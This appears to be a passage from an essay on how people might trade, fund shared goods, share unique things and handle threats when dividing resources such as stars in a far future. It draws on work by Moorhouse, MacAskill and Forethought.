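Two groups that each want as much as possible can still both gain if the same resources can serve them both. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of one group that wants bliss and another that wants wisdom, which might together build a society of people who are both blissful and wise. They doubt that this will usually work, because the best way to produce what one group wants is likely to be very specific and useless to the other. Compromise may be especially hard for people with similar outlooks. For example, two believers who agree that worship matters most but worship different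 gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

If two groups each hold half the resources, each starts with 50% of what it wants, so even a trade that combined their goals perfectly could only double that. A hundred equal groups could each gain a hundredfold, but only if someone found a use of resources that was nearly ideal for all of them.

The result also depends on whether people trade before or after extrapolation. Extrapolation might make modest people ambitious, which would leave fewer sellers. It could also rule out some deals altogether, because the extrapolated people may know too much to insure each other. Forethought describes Beth, who wants to be sure of having enough, and Bill, for whom twice the resources are twice as good. While neither knows whether private owners will get to divide up space, Bill can insure Beth against the possibility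 that they won't, in return for some of her stars if they do. Once they know the answer, one of them has no reason to sign.

### Good causes that nobody will fund alone

Some wishes would go unmet even though everyone shares them. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. An owner can fill hers with simulations of herself, which only she values, or with flourishing civilizations, which everyone values a little. Suppose a galaxy of flourishing civilizations is worth 1 to every owner, and a galaxy of simulations is worth 1,000 to the owner being simulated.

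Each owner does best by not switching her own domain to civilizations, because she would give up 1,000 and gain 1. So nobody switches and everyone has 1,000, although everyone would have a million if they all switched.

Forethought found it surprisingly hard to design a contract for the owners to sign, though it had hoped one would work. If the contract takes effect only when all million owners sign, a single refusal blocks it. If 90% are enough, each owner can hope to be among the 10% who get the benefit without paying. An owner who expects the contract could even alter her own mind so that she no longer cares about civilizations. Nobody would then ask her to sign, and the others would pay for what she used to want. But every owner has the same temptation, and if they all act on it, nobody will be left to pay.

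Forethought prefers to spread power widely and keep a government that can tax people for causes they vote for. It warns against a future in which individuals have complete control of their own resources. This is a serious objection to private domains, because the more control each owner has over her property, the harder it is to pay for anything all the owners want.

However, a tax on stars needn't interfere with how anyone lives. If the government took half of Ben's share, he would have about six stars left, and he needs only one. He would keep his immunity as long as the government used what it took somewhere else and never made keeping the rest depend on his lamps.

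People might also vote to fund the wrong things, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers, an example from the essay. They might also prefer narrower causes. A nationalist who values his own country's good a hundred times as much as humanity's would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people, since 100 × 1 billion is more than 10 billion. And the thousandfold gain depends on people valuing both kinds of spending in proportion. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their money to good causes, however much good it does, so a better deal wouldn't persuade them to give more.

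A shared culture is harder to fund than a good cause, because it needs people to take part. Anna could fund a school on every planet, but a language stays shared only if families keep speaking it. If each household has a world that suits it perfectly, with its own songs and jokes, people will have less and less to say to one another, which they may all regret while still preferring their own songs.

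### Wanting what there is only one of

More space won't produce a second Ben, and *Stratified Utopia* makes a similar point about places. Some religious people care about Jerusalem, Mecca or the Ganges, and a perfect copy in another galaxy wouldn't satisfy them. If two faiths want the same hill, they conflict however many empty planets there are. They could take turns, like Ord's pair on Sundays, or one could pay the other to stay away.

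People are harder to share than hills because they have wishes of their own. If Anna and Ben both want to live together, they can join their planets. If only Anna wants to, Ben's secure domain allows him to refuse.

She can still pay him to visit on Sundays. If a visit is worth 10 to her and bores him by only 1, they can agree on a price. But she wanted him to enjoy the visits and to come because he likes her, and he can't sell her that. (With good enough technology he could sell her a change in himself, so that he would look forward to Sundays. Some people would find that touching and others would find it horrible.)

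Popular people's time would be scarce. Suppose a million admirers each want to spend one evening a year with the same singer. Even with no evenings off, she can see only 365 of them, which leaves 99.96% disappointed. She might agree to be copied, but then the admirers would have to accept spending the evening with a copy.

Wishes about rank have the same problem, since only one person can be the most admired. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that rivals could agree not to waste resources on a contest that leaves everyone's position unchanged. That would save resources, but anyone who wanted a higher rank would still not have it.

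### Threats between neighbours

Anna's willingness to pay for dark skies gives other people a reason to light them. Suppose a third owner, Carl, has no interest in lamps, and lighting his planet would cost him half a unit. If he announces that he is about to light it, Anna will pay up to 10 to stop him. This payment looks just like the one she makes to Ben, and differs only in what each man would have done if she hadn't cared, which is the concern of counterfactual trust.

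Carl doesn't need to touch Anna's planet, so a secure domain doesn't protect her from him. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a nastier case, in which someone threatens to mistreat large numbers of animals unless an animal lover hands over resources. Whatever the animal lover does, he will probably think the world is worse than if the person threatening him had never existed. That person may not want anyone to suffer, unlike the fanatics who gained so much in parliamentary CEV.

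Carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the future's value. If people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, and bad things count as much as good ones, the future is worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 of its maximum. If bad things count a hundred times as much, it is worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing.

Moorhouse and MacAskill examine what trade would achieve under different views of value. They call a future mostly great if it achieves most of the value it could have had.

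| View of value | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| It has an upper limit, and bad things count about as much as good | Mostly great future likely | Likely |
| It has an upper limit, and bad things count for much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| It has an upper limit, and good things can't make up for bad ones | Unlikely | Likely |
| It grows in proportion to resources, without limit | Unlikely, unless rivals can use the same resources | Unlikely, with the same exception |

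Even if every victim pays up and nobody carries out a threat, scrupulous people lose resources to unscrupulous ones. One remedy is a ban on threats, like the one Roko wanted for ELYSIUM. But legal systems mostly forbid only threats to commit a crime, and lighting your own planet isn't a crime. A common rule against cruelty would protect the animals but wouldn't stop Carl from lighting his lamps. The AI could refuse to enforce any contract that paid someone not to do something, which would stop Carl but also prevent the honest deal with Ben. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that a law that reliably prevented destructive threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

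### Would private worlds be a waste?

A utilitarian could object that even a peaceful division wastes nearly all the happiness that was possible. Ben's planet may delight Ben and still contain very little happiness for the matter and energy it uses. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that the best futures are a narrow target, which society would have to aim at. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that the vast majority of possible experiences probably produce less than half as much value per unit of resources as the best ones. The gap could be much larger. If the best use of a star would create a thousand times as much happiness as a typical owner's use of it, a galaxy of contented owners would have 0.1% of the happiness it could have had.

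Whether this is waste depends on what the stars should be used for. Someone who cared most about wilderness could call the utilitarian's galaxy wasted, and so could anyone else with a plan for the whole of it. The complaint is therefore another wish about what happens everywhere, and the person who makes it can, like Anna, offer something in exchange.

Her chances depend on what Ben wants to do with his spare stars. If he is happy with one, she can buy the other 11.5 for very little, and if nearly everyone is like him, most of the galaxy will go to people like her. But if he finds he wants a copy of himself around every star he owns, he won't sell, and neither will anyone else who wants the same.
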